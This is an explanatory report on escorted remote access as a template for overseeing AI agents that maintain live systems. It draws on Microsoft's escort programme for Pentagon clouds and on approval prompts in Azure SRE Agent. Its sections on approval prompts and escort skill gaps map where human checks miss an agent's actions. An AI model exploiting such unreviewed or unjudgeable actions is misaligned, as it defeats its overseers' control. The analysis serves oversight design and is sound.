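# Escorted remote access as a model for AI agents that maintain sensitive systems

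## What is escorted access?

Escorted access lets a person without clearance for a computer system work on it through, or supervised by, someone who has clearance. Organisations use it when the person who knows how to do the work isn't allowed to do it alone. Suppose a server in a government data centre fails. The engineer who knows the faulty software works abroad, and the government has never vetted her, so she may not log in. A colleague with a security clearance may log in, but he cannot repair the software alone. She files a request to take the job, he picks it up, and the two meet on a video call. She explains in a sentence or two that she wants to install a fix, then sends him the commands as text. He pastes them into the server's command line and tells her what came back, and they repeat this until the server works. In the best-documented case, ProPublica, an American investigative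 news organisation, found that Microsoft used much the same process to let engineers in China help maintain Defense Department systems.

The engineer in this example is the less-trusted party, meaning a technician or AI agent that the system's owner has not vetted to the standard required for direct access. The term does not imply that she has bad intentions. Her colleague is the escort, the cleared person who supervises the session. He is also acting as a human relay, because he enters commands that she has written. The server is a production system, a live system that people depend on rather than a test copy, so a bad command immediately affects real users and data.

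He usually has less technical knowledge than she does, which creates a skill gap between the person who checks a command and the person who wrote it. Bad hiring may contribute to the gap, but she was called in because he couldn't repair the server himself.

### Four levels of access

How much power the less-trusted party has depends mostly on who writes the commands and who runs them.

| Level | Who writes the command | Who runs it | What the cleared person does |
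|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Less-trusted party | Less-trusted party | Nothing during the work |
| Supervised control | Less-trusted party | Less-trusted party | Watches, and can cut the session off |
| Human relay | Less-trusted party | Escort | Enters each command, or refuses to |
| View-only advice | Cleared administrator | Cleared administrator | Decides on the remedy and carries it out |

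Direct control can be temporary. NIST, the US government's standards body, notes that vendors and consultants sometimes need to get into a system with little or no notice, and that an organisation may then issue them credentials that work only once or for a very short period. This is a form of just-in-time access, which grants permission for one task and a limited time instead of a permanent right. In supervised control, a visiting technician works at the keyboard while an employee watches. A shared screen can allow the same arrangement remotely.

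The line between human relay and view-only advice is harder to enforce than the table suggests. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, told ProPublica that experts under escort have "no direct, hands-on access to government systems" and only offer recommendations to the authorised administrators who do the work. That describes view-only advice. But ProPublica also reported that the escorts copied and pasted the engineers' commands, which is a relay. The outsider has no hands-on access in either arrangement. The difference is whether the administrator worked out what to type. An administrator who pastes in a recommendation word for word, without knowing what it will do, is acting as a relay, even if the arrangement is officially described as advice.

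The levels also rank only the power to change things, so they indicate little about what the less-trusted party can see. An adviser who cannot alter any files may still read confidential records on a shared screen, and in a relay the engineer needs to know the result of her last command before she can write the next.

### Approval prompts and typed commands

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands. Some agents already maintain live systems. Microsoft sells one for its Azure cloud, called Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). In Review mode, the agent investigates a fault, proposes a fix and waits for an administrator to click Approve or Deny. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes a restart, and warns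 of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. This kind of request is called an approval prompt. It asks a person to allow or refuse an action, which the software itself carries out if it is allowed.

This arrangement is closer to supervised control than to human relay, even though a person must approve the proposal. Once the administrator clicks to approve, the agent carries out the action itself, using its own permissions or temporary access that it has requested from the user. In a relay, the less-trusted party has no working credentials, so nothing happens without the escort.

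This matters most for actions that no prompt covers. Microsoft's Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. An agent can send an email, post a message to colleagues or query an outside data source without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. Commands that only read information from Azure also run without approval. A designer who uses approval prompts therefore has to decide in advance which actions are worth a person's attention, and any action left out runs without review. In a strict relay, the escort has to relay every action, even a harmless query, which makes the work slower and much more tedious.

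The approval requirement can also loosen. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but each new incident response plan and scheduled task defaults to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous. The prompts therefore serve partly as a trial period, and customers who follow this advice will see fewer of them over time.

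AI agents can also work at the other levels. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation describes a form of view-only advice, a read-only mode in which the agent inspects applications and advises people on what to do. Even in this mode, the agent sometimes received a broader "contributor" role, but only to read configuration data. A human relay for an AI system needs no special product, since a person can act as one by copying a command from a chatbot into a terminal.

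### What an escort is for

The word "escort" covers four jobs, and they call for quite different abilities.

One of the escort's jobs is to hold the credentials. The less-trusted party has no account on the server, so she cannot log back in alone later, and someone who hacks her laptop will not find the server's password. This job requires a clearance and some care with passwords, but no engineering skill. However, holding the credentials does not restrict the content of the commands, so whoever writes the text that the escort pastes in can do anything the escort's account is allowed to do.

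Another is to screen commands before they run and refuse the bad ones. The skill gap makes this hard. A single line can start a program thousands of lines long, and the escort learns very little from reading that line unless he knows what the program does. For remote maintenance, NIST offers organisations an optional rule that someone must approve each session, and it expects the approver to know enough about security and the system to judge whether the proposed work is appropriate. A relay lets the escort judge every command rather than just the session as a whole, which is a stronger check if he knows enough to use it.

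The escort may also witness and record. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on its escort system, told ProPublica that an escort doesn't stop foreign developers from doing bad things but allows for "a recording and a witness." A record can deter a person who has a job to lose, and it helps investigators afterwards. An audit log, which stores who did what on a system and when, can do much of this automatically. But in a relay, the commands run under the escort's account, so the log will attribute the engineer's work to the escort unless someone also keeps the messages in which the engineer sent the commands.

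Last, the escort can stop the session. Erickson said an escort who suspects malicious activity will end the session and file an incident report. This works against harm that unfolds slowly, such as a lengthy file transfer or an attack that needs twenty steps. It does little against a command that deletes a database in under a second, and it does not remove a program the escort installed ten minutes earlier.

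An arrangement can cover some of these jobs and not others. With Microsoft's approval prompt, for instance, a person screens certain actions, but the agent still holds its own permissions. An escort with a clearance and no technical training can hold the credentials but is close to useless at screening. So an owner who knows that a human is in the session knows little until they also know which of the four jobs that human can do.

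### The rule for visitors in the server room

Escorting is much older than cloud computing. An older Defense Department rule for classified systems, which the website STIG Viewer reproduces as *PRMP-2 Maintenance Personnel*, lets uncleared people do maintenance if "a fully cleared and technically qualified escort" monitors everything they do and records it in a log. The accompanying guidance, which cites a 1987 personnel security regulation, lists the log's minimum contents: the visitor's name, Social Security number, position, employer and clearance level, the escort's name, the system, the start and stop times, and a summary of the work. Staff must also clear the workspace of all classified material before the visitor enters.

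The current federal version is MA-5, "Maintenance Personnel", an entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards usually called SP 800-53. Under MA-5, an organisation must have a process for authorising maintenance staff and keep a list of those it has authorised. It must verify that anyone working without an escort has the required access authorisations. It must also designate people with both those authorisations and the "technical competence" to supervise staff who lack the authorisations. NIST explains that the competence relates to the maintenance being performed, so general familiarity with computers may not be enough. MA-5 does not prescribe a test or certificate for it.

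The basic control has five enhancements, which an organisation may adopt or a regulator may impose. The first covers people who lack clearances or are not US citizens. Their escorts must be people who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified." Before the visitor starts, the organisation must also wipe the system's volatile storage (memory that loses its contents when the power goes off) and remove or disconnect its permanent storage and secure it. If that is impossible, the organisation must devise alternative controls. NIST says the purpose is to deny these people "visual and electronic access" to classified information or to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

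The other enhancements are narrower. The second requires security clearances for people who maintain classified systems, and the third requires them to be US citizens. The fourth allows cleared foreign nationals to maintain classified systems only if allied governments own and run those systems, alone or jointly with the United States. The fifth extends the authorisation check to unescorted cleaners and building staff who work near the machines.

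The first enhancement doesn't rely heavily on the escort, because the data is supposed to be gone before the visitor touches the machine. If the escort misses something, the visitor should have no data to steal, but could still leave something harmful behind.

### When the visitor is remote

ProPublica describes this guidance as concerned with on-site work. MA-5 is worded more broadly, and NIST cross-references it with MA-4, its control on maintenance over a network. But the clause about storage is clearly written for a machine that someone can switch off and open. Removing the disks from a live cloud service would shut down the service that needs repair.

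Cloud rules reflect this. FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel*, a page from the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, reproduces both parts of the first enhancement. It then notes that the Class C baseline, one of the programme's sets of minimum requirements, includes only the part about escorts and not the part about clearing the data first. That is probably unavoidable, but it means that, of the on-site rule's two protections, a provider that meets only this minimum keeps just the one that depends on the escort's abilities.

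Remote work also removes some physical safeguards. In a server room, the escort can see the visitor's hands, and NIST has separate rules for inspecting her tools, checking her disks for malicious code and stopping equipment that contains the organisation's data from leaving. A remote engineer uses a laptop at her own desk, where the escort cannot tell whether someone else is reading over her shoulder or whether she is recording the call. MA-4 makes up for some of this by requiring organisations to approve and monitor remote maintenance, authenticate the engineer strongly, keep records and close the connection when the work ends. Optional additions include reviewing the logs for anomalous behaviour and requiring the engineer's machine to be about as secure as the one she is servicing.

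A remote relay has one advantage over in-person escorting. A visitor in the server room had her hands on the machine, and an escort who looked away for a moment could miss what she did. In a relay, everything a remote visitor does to the system has to arrive as text or as a file, and the escort can hold it for as long as he likes before running it. He could in principle see everything, but nearly all of the protection against a harmful command depends on whether he understands what he sees.

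An AI agent could take the remote engineer's place in this arrangement with little change to the procedure. It may know the software better than the person responsible for the system, it can work entirely through text, and the owner has not vetted it as they would an employee with direct access. A cleared person could hold the credentials, read each command the agent writes, enter it, keep the record and stop when something looks wrong. The comparison is weaker on trust, since clearances and citizenship rules are meant for judging people, and closest on the skill gap. NIST requires a technically qualified escort, and an owner who hands maintenance to an AI agent because qualified people are scarce will have trouble finding one.

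## How did Microsoft's digital escorts work?

Microsoft ran short of qualified people with security clearances when it began selling cloud services to the US government. Many of the engineers who knew its software worked in India, China and the European Union, and Defense Department rules barred foreigners from the systems they were needed to support. Microsoft therefore used digital escorts, US-based workers with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. The practice had been running for nearly a decade when ProPublica revealed it in July 2025.

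### The citizenship rule

Under FedRAMP, which began in 2011, cloud companies had to show how they would ensure that staff working with sensitive federal data had the right authorisations and background checks. A 2014 memo from the Defense Department's chief information officer let the department's branches buy commercial cloud services that met at least FedRAMP's requirements and those of the department's own Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA set out its requirements in the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) and its later editions.

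Microsoft used escorts at Levels 4 and 5 of the Impact Levels that DISA uses to sort information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, including data used in direct support of military operations. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems and information that needs stronger protection. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret.

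For those two levels, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a cloud company's staff who have access to the information, or to the systems that process it, to be US citizens, US nationals or "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. It also states that "No Foreign persons may have such access."

Whether Microsoft's foreign engineers had access to Pentagon systems depends on what counts as access. Microsoft told ProPublica that its global workers "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems." On that reading, an engineer in China can write a command for a Pentagon server without having access to it, provided that a cleared American enters the command. Microsoft similarly said on its customer forum that foreign nationals might help with support problems that don't require access to the government environment,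 but its example was a printing problem in Word, which is very different from changing a live server. DISA's concern extends beyond direct access to staff whose responsibilities "can affect the security" of the technology that holds the department's data. An engineer who writes commands for a government server seems to fit that description, even if someone else enters them.

DISA's guide lets cleaners and maintenance workers who have no electronic access to the systems enter server rooms with "a proper escort" instead of a background investigation. At Level 5, it also allows a subordinate administrator to work under a more thoroughly vetted one, but the subordinate still needs a background investigation. Neither provision covers an unvetted engineer who works on the system from abroad.

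### "The path of least resistance"

Microsoft assigned Indy Crowley, a senior programme manager whose colleagues called him the "FedRAMP whisperer," to reassure federal officials. Crowley told ProPublica that he went directly to FedRAMP's leaders and argued that the company's global workforce added little risk. He once pressed an official on who had written the code in other suppliers' products, such as IBM's. The official couldn't say for certain that only US citizens had worked on the product, and Crowley argued that the government should treat the cloud no differently. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a buyer can test a finished product before installing it, whereas a maintenance engineer sends commands to a live system that already holds the government's data.

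Defense officials made the most demands. They asked who from Microsoft would be "behind the curtain" and raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Crowley said this was not viable because the extra labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. "So you find what's good enough," he said, describing escorts as "the path of least resistance." ProPublica reports no figure for those costs, and the claim comes from the company that would have had to do the hiring. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the concept from the start, gave speed as a second motive, saying escorts let the company "go to market faster."

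A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the idea as too risky, but that Crowley and Tom Keane, then the vice president in charge of the Azure cloud platform, dismissed their concerns. According to this person, Keane liked the plan because it would let the company scale up, and "people who got in the way of scaling up did not stay." Crowley said he didn't recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond. The account comes from only one anonymous source, who left before the system went live.

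In June 2016, Microsoft announced that it had FedRAMP approval to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It also announced Defense Department approval for Level 4, with dedicated regions for Level 5 still to come. Around the same time, it began using escorts, hiring the first ones through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. A sceptical project manager on that contract told Microsoft that the pay it had set was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

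### The design in Microsoft's patents

A ProPublica researcher found several patents by searching the US Patent Office's website for "Microsoft" and "escort", and the reporters used the inventors' names to find people who had built the system. The earliest detailed account is Microsoft's *Incident management to maintain control of restricted data in cloud computing environments*, a November 2015 application whose inventors include Keane and Nair. According to the application, the people with permission to see restricted data may be too few, or may lack the expertise, to fix everything that goes wrong. The engineers who could help may live in another country and may not have gone through the same security screening.

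The inventors offer four ways to use those engineers anyway.

| Method | What the unscreened engineer can do | What the screened operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Automated operations | Nothing during the incident, because software applies a known fix | Approves the fix in advance |
| Remote operations | Selects operations for the system to run | Approves the riskier ones and removes restricted data from the results |
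| Just-in-time access | Works on the system directly, with limited rights and for a limited time | Decides on requests that the software does not approve automatically |
| Escort session | Works with the operator's own access rights | Watches, and can end the session |

They also rank the methods by data security. Automated and remote operations come first because the engineer never enters the production system, and just-in-time access comes second. Escort sessions "likely provide the lowest level of data security", since the engineer gets all of the escort's access and may see restricted data before anyone can react. Microsoft filed this application about seven months before it announced its FedRAMP approval, so some of the people who developed escorting had already ranked it below the alternatives by the time of the announcement.

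The ranking, like nearly everything else in the patent, is about who can see restricted data. The patent deals with changes to the system mainly where they would let the engineer reach that data. Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer, described the job to ProPublica in much the same way. He said escorts are "somewhat technically proficient" but are mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal information. This helps explain the choice of staff, since an escort can recognise a customer's file on the screen without being able to follow the engineer's commands. He would need to follow them to catch sabotage.

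Remote operations, which the inventors considered safer, work much like the approval prompts in Microsoft's AI agent for Azure. Operations that cannot expose restricted data run immediately, and the others wait for a person's approval. The patent also describes a similar path to autonomy, in which software learns from past incidents which fixes work and recommends them to an engineer. Once confidence in a fix is high enough, the system may apply it without approval.

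In the patent's escort session, the escort and the engineer see the same screen, and each has a working mouse and keyboard. The escort logs in with his own credentials, then supervises while the engineer does the troubleshooting. The escort who spoke to ProPublica described a relay instead, in which the escort copies and pastes what the engineer sends. That account is the better guide to daily practice, because a patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it built. The relay is also safer, because nothing runs until the escort enters it.

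A second application, from June 2019, reveals more about how escorting had worked until then. Microsoft's *Access management system with an escort-admin session engine*, which also lists Nair as an inventor, describes an engineer who emails an escort to ask for access. The escort usually agrees because the two teams already know each other, and the engineer then gets all the escort's rights. The inventors call these rights "overly broad" and warn that the arrangement depends on personal trust, that it cannot grow with the business, and that "compliance requirements are not being met." Inventors have a reason to make the old way look bad, and these write about "conventional" systems without naming a customer. But they also use the word "currently", and they worked for the company that ran digital escorts.

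Their remedy tied the escort's rights to the job. Software checks the engineer's request against a policy written by the team responsible for that part of the cloud, then finds an escort. During the session, the escort can do only what the policy allows for that engineer, who watches on a shared remote desktop. The escort loses this access when the session ends. A harmful command could then damage only what the job required the engineer to touch, even if the escort didn't understand the command.

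### One job, from ticket to log

Suppose a firewall in a Defense Department cloud needs an update. ProPublica's reporting and a contractor's job advertisement together give the sequence.

1. An engineer in China files an online ticket, and a US-based escort picks it up. Escorts also sort the incoming tickets and pass them to suitable colleagues.
2. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly describes the job. It might be the firewall update, a fix for a bug, or a review of logs to find the cause of a fault.
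3. The engineer sends the commands, and the escort pastes them into the government cloud with limited inspection and shares the results.
4. The escort writes notes on the request during and after the session, which go into the ticket's history. The cloud separately keeps its own audit log.

ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft gave the Defense Department in February 2025. Under the plan, a screened operator provides escorted access "whenever non-screened personnel request access" to the government cloud. The plan did not mention that those personnel included foreigners.

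Insight Global, a staffing company that ProPublica identified as a Microsoft contractor, published the advertisement *DoD Secret Cleared Escort* (2024), which doesn't name the client. It describes the escort team as "the front door of the service while taking direction from the requesting engineers." The escort should work out what the engineer needs and maintain "a positive customer experience", and the job requires customer service skills. So the escort is supposed to supervise the engineer and also treat the engineer as a customer. The listed duties include protecting confidential information from "spillage", an industry term for a data leak, but not refusing a command that looks wrong.

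### Who the escorts were

A current escort at Insight Global told ProPublica that the company's team of roughly 50 people handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. That is somewhere between 4 and 20 a month for each escort, not counting any work for engineers in other countries. Insight Global told applicants to expect "downtime" in the first few months, which they should use for training. New escorts, at least, probably had time to check a command before running it, though they may not have known what to look for.

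Insight Global was one of several suppliers. Leidos took over Lockheed Martin's IT business in 2016, and ProPublica traced other escorts to ASM Research, a subsidiary of the consulting company Accenture. ProPublica's reporters found over 100 people on LinkedIn who had worked at Insight Global or mentioned digital escorting in their profiles. Most had recently left the military. Recent veterans often already have an active clearance, which makes them easier to hire.

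The 2024 advertisement offered $18 to $28 an hour. A year and a half later, Insight Global's *DoD Secret Cleared Escort* (2025) offered $27 to $34 for the same duties. Applicants needed a secret-level clearance, which ProPublica describes as the main prerequisite. The escort it interviewed agreed: "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers."

The advertisement does require some experience of maintaining production systems, such as installing security patches and renewing certificates. Experience with PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, is "highly preferred", which the advertisement explains as being able to "read and run pre-written" commands. Programming is only "nice to have". Insight Global told ProPublica that it checks applicants' technical abilities at interview and trains the people it hires. An applicant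 who met all of these requirements could run a routine command and often say what it did, but would have much more trouble understanding an unfamiliar program from a specialist.

DISA's rules didn't require more. The Defense Department sets experience, training and certification standards for its own cybersecurity workforce, but DISA exempts commercial cloud companies from them at Levels 2 to 5 because it is hard to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains. These companies must still train their security staff, and assessors check that they do.

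Insight Global was still recruiting escorts in 2026, after Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. Its February advertisement, *Cleared IT Specialist* (2026), offered $27 to $34 an hour for "virtual escort services". A June advertisement with the same title offered $18 to $23, and the duties still included running pre-written commands and sharing the results. Neither advertisement names the client, so they don't establish that Microsoft still uses escorts.

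### Lockbox and the other safeguards

Microsoft presented the escort as one of several protections. It told ProPublica that escorts receive training in protecting sensitive data, preventing harm and using the specific commands for the environment. It also cited an internal review called Lockbox and automated code reviews. Nair also mentioned audit logs, which he said could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and concluded that "residual risk is minimal."

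Lockbox controls who can access a system and for how long. A spokesperson would say only that it involves review by a Microsoft employee in the United States, but Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* explains how it works for the company's ordinary engineers. These engineers start with no privileged access to the production system and no access to customers' content. To become eligible for an account, they must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval. They repeat the training every year and the screening every two years. When an engineer needs access for a particular job, she requests just-in-time access to the relevant resources through Lockbox. Lockbox automatically rejects requests outside her role, an authorised reviewer decides on the rest, and the access expires after the approved period.

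According to the same page, engineers also connect from locked-down workstations with restricted software and disabled USB ports, and Microsoft monitors the connections for unusual activity. In a relay, the escort's machine, not the engineer's, connects to the government cloud, so these precautions would protect the escort's end of the call but would not stop the engineer at the other end from sending a bad command.

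Lockbox helps more when the approved access is narrower. If the escort's temporary rights cover only one firewall, a hidden instruction to copy someone's mailbox will fail even if nobody spots it. Erickson said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems through an escort, which suggests that the rights were fairly narrow. The 2019 patent suggests that they had once been too broad. But the Lockbox reviewer approves access before the session starts, so they can't check commands that the engineer writes after seeing the first results.

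Microsoft said that its automated code reviews "quickly detect and prevent the introduction of vulnerabilities", which would matter if an engineer tried to slip a flaw into a software update, but it did not make clear whether the reviews also cover scripts that engineers send to escorts over Teams. Audit logs cover the session, but they usually record a harmful command only after it has run. Of the safeguards that Microsoft named, only the escort clearly had the chance to judge each command before it took effect.

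Microsoft also sells Customer Lockbox, a version of Lockbox that requires someone at the customer's organisation to approve an engineer's request to see the customer's data. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires. The system logs each decision.

Microsoft lists three situations in which the customer gets no such request. The first is an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident, when Microsoft's staff can act without asking. Microsoft calls these "break glass" events and says that they are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. The second is when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, for example while recording network traffic. The third is when someone outside the company makes a legal demand for data.

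Customer Lockbox has a larger gap because it applies only when an engineer needs customer data, and Microsoft says that most of its support work doesn't require any. An engineer who updates a firewall can weaken the security of a whole system without opening any customer files, and the customer would receive no request to approve.

### Other government clouds

Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica in July 2025 that it had used a similar escort arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive but unclassified information for federal bodies other than the Defense Department. FedRAMP approved this cloud for "moderate" impact data, whose loss could have a serious adverse effect on an agency or on individuals. Its users have included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's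 Antitrust Division has used it for criminal and civil investigations. Foreign engineers, including some in China, helped maintain it for years, although Microsoft had described it to customers as a service supported by screened US persons. After ProPublica's questions, the company said it was taking steps similar to those it had taken for the Defense Department, but wouldn't give details.

Microsoft offers European customers a related service, Data Guardian, in which staff who live in Europe approve its engineers' remote access and monitor it in real time. Microsoft records each access in a ledger designed to reveal tampering. The engineers use their own connection while a local employee watches, so the service is closer to supervised control than to a relay.

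ProPublica also asked Microsoft's main competitors whether they used support staff in China. Amazon Web Services said that it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Oracle gave a similar answer about its federal customers. Neither statement rules out the use of engineers in other countries, with or without escorts. Google said that it has no digital escort programme and that its sensitive systems are supported by trained staff who meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. Crowley had rejected essentially this option as too expensive. Google did not say what it costs or how many systems it covers, but its answer suggests that a large cloud company can staff at least some government work without escorts.

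## What failed in the digital escort system?

Microsoft's escorts were supposed to catch harmful commands from foreign engineers, but many of them couldn't. This is the best-documented failure. The engineers also learned about the government's systems by helping to fix them, and people who warned about the arrangement saw no result. Most of the officials responsible for Pentagon data seem not to have known it existed. However, nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used an escorted session to steal or damage anything.

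### Commands the escorts could not judge

The main account comes from an escort who was working for Insight Global in 2025 and spoke to ProPublica anonymously, for fear of professional repercussions. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said. An engineer could, for example, install an update that let an outsider into the network. The escort was sure that somebody would eventually notice, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before damage was done.

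According to the escort, Insight Global's training fell far short of closing the skill gap. Experience on the job didn't close it either, because the work varied too much. This suggests that better pay or stricter hiring would have solved only part of the problem, since even a good engineer would struggle to check the work of specialists in many different products.

Matthew Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system and mostly defends it, agrees with the anonymous employee on this point, which helps because one anonymous source is weak evidence. He gave the example of a script, a file of commands that run together, named "fix_servers.sh". If the script actually did something malicious, he wrote, escorts "would have no idea." Erickson also said that when a cloud service has an underlying fault, only the people who work on that service know enough to fix it. An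 escort would need much of the same knowledge to check the repair.

Microsoft said it expects escorts "to perform a variety of technical tasks", which it sets out in its contracts with suppliers. But someone can follow technical instructions competently without recognising when they are harmful. ProPublica reports no figures for how often escorts refused a command or ended a session, and no test of whether they would catch a harmful command. So there is good evidence that escorts could miss an attack, but no evidence of how often they would have.

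### What the engineers could learn

An engineer can't repair a system without learning about it, even without touching it. Microsoft's defence relied heavily on the claim that foreign engineers never touched the government's systems, but ProPublica found that they had detailed knowledge of the federal cloud that hackers could exploit. ProPublica doesn't list the details, but the engineers' ordinary work suggests some of them. An engineer who updates a firewall needs to know what it lets through, and one who reviews logs may see how the machines connect and where they fail.

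David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), called any visibility into the department's network a "huge risk." Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that a foreign intelligence service could use what it learned from a less sensitive government cloud to "swim upstream" to more sensitive systems.

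Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said China's intelligence services could exploit the arrangement by placing one of their own people in a support job or by questioning the engineers who already had those jobs. He said a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security forces. Questioning an engineer requires no malicious command, and the engineer might have been honest when she did the work.

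A more skilled escort wouldn't have prevented this, because the engineer needs the technical results to do her job. Banning hands-on work doesn't prevent it either. Yet in August 2025, the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told ProPublica that some foreign engineers might continue to support Pentagon infrastructure under escort, with "view-only" capabilities.

### Ignored warnings

Two of the warnings came before or around the time escorting began. A Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the idea as too risky, and a project manager on the Lockheed Martin contract doubted that the pay would attract suitable people, but Microsoft went ahead.

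The Insight Global escort told Microsoft about the skill gap repeatedly over several years, as recently as April 2025, and also told Insight Global's lawyers. By the escort's account, Microsoft offered thanks and Insight Global said it would take the concerns under advisement. Neither company answered ProPublica's questions about this, and Microsoft said only that it meets its contractors regularly "to discuss operations and surface questions or concerns." Microsoft may have made changes that the escort never saw, such as closer monitoring. But the escort would probably have noticed a real improvement in training, and was still describing the same problem in July.

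Tom Schiller, a software developer who had learned about escorting while working briefly as a contractor for Insight Global, took his warning to the government in 2024. He contacted a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several federal lawmakers. By July, his complaint had reached the office of DISA's inspector general, which investigates waste, fraud and abuse within the agency. Schiller said the office interviewed him under oath and separately interviewed three other people connected to Insight Global.

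The office closed the case in August 2024. The assistant inspector general for investigations wrote to Schiller that the matter was "not within the avenue of redress by DISA IG" and was "best addressed by the appropriate DISA management." The office had passed his information to those managers.

The inspector general's office decided that someone else should handle the complaint, and nothing public shows that anyone did. The office did not find that the complaint was false. The following year, ProPublica asked DISA about escorting. A spokesman contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this." DISA acknowledged that it used escorts after Microsoft explained where its paperwork mentioned them. The agency did not answer questions about Schiller's complaint.

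The complaint also contradicts the Pentagon's later account of when it found out. The Department of Defense's August 2025 news article *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* says the department learned of the programme only the month before. Hegseth may well have been unaware of it until then, but the department's hotline had received a warning in 2024, and the inspector general of one of its agencies had looked into it.

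Schiller was a difficult source to trust. He called escorting a "CYBER 9-11" and believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese Communist Party, a theory for which ProPublica found no proof. But his description of the escort's job matched Insight Global's advertisement almost exactly. Anyone who received his complaint had to separate his speculation about the reasons from a claim they could check, that engineers in China were writing commands for Pentagon systems. Nothing shows that his theories caused the complaint to stall.

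### The 125-page security plan

Cloud companies must regularly give the government a System Security Plan, which describes how they will protect its systems. Officials then decide whether the protections are acceptable. Microsoft's plan for DISA was dated 28 February 2025, about six months after the inspector general had referred Schiller's complaint to the agency's managers. Microsoft covered escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access", distinguishing between people who had passed background screening for its government cloud and people who had not and would need an escort.

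ProPublica, which obtained a copy of the plan, found no reference to foreign engineers or to Microsoft's operations in China. Microsoft also didn't disclose that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. A reviewer could easily have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean Americans whose background checks were incomplete, especially since DISA's own rules barred foreigners from access. The plan therefore omitted who wrote the commands and who checked them, both of which a reviewer would need to know to judge the arrangement.

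Microsoft maintains that it disclosed escorting and that the government approved it. That is true in a narrow sense, since DISA reviewed and accepted a plan that described escorts. Microsoft also said its earlier submissions contained similar wording. It refused to release them, citing security, so outsiders can't check whether any mentioned China. Neither Microsoft nor the Defense Department has explained the omissions in the 2025 plan.

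John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts. "I probably should have known about this," he told ProPublica. After the security plan came to light, he blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". But even a basic question, such as who the unscreened people were and where they worked, would have forced Microsoft to either mention China or give a false answer.

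According to Indy Crowley, Defense officials questioned him about Microsoft's global workforce before escorting began. Whatever they learned seems not to have reached the people who were reading Microsoft's plans nearly a decade later.

The Justice Department had a stricter rule. Unless it granted a waiver, only US citizens could "access or assist in the development, operation, management, or maintenance" of its computer systems. An engineer who writes maintenance commands is clearly assisting in maintenance, so the rule would apply even if, as Microsoft argued, its engineers had no direct access. The department used GCC High, a Microsoft government cloud intended for more sensitive work than the basic Government Community Cloud. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that engineers in China had helped service GCC High. A Justice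 Department employee told the two ProPublica reporters that department officials had learned this from the outlet's earlier investigation.

Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High had not mentioned foreign engineers. A spokesperson said that the company had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Even if it did, later officials would naturally have consulted the plan, and they could do little to enforce a stricter rule without knowing that anyone was breaking it.

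### The assessor that Microsoft paid

FedRAMP and the Defense Department both rely on outside firms to check whether cloud companies meet their requirements. The government considers these firms independent, although the companies they assess hire and pay them. Microsoft used one such firm, Kratos, for its original government authorisations and the annual assessments that followed. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos was therefore in a much better position than the officials to find out who the engineers were.

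A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several authorisations compared Microsoft's role to "leading the witness" and said, "The government approved what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve." A former official at the General Services Administration, the agency that houses FedRAMP, said the system was like a restaurant hiring and paying its own health inspector.

Kratos "vehemently denies" that its services are "pay for play." It said an independent non-profit group accredits and audits it for impartiality, competence and independence, and that its staff are "beyond reproach in their work." Microsoft said it had simply followed FedRAMP's requirement to use a certified assessor.

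Kratos also said that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately." But it did not say whether Microsoft had documented escorting accurately in the plan it gave DISA, and it did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners. Either the assessors knew and the plan still reached DISA without that information, or they watched demonstrations of the process without learning who the engineers were.

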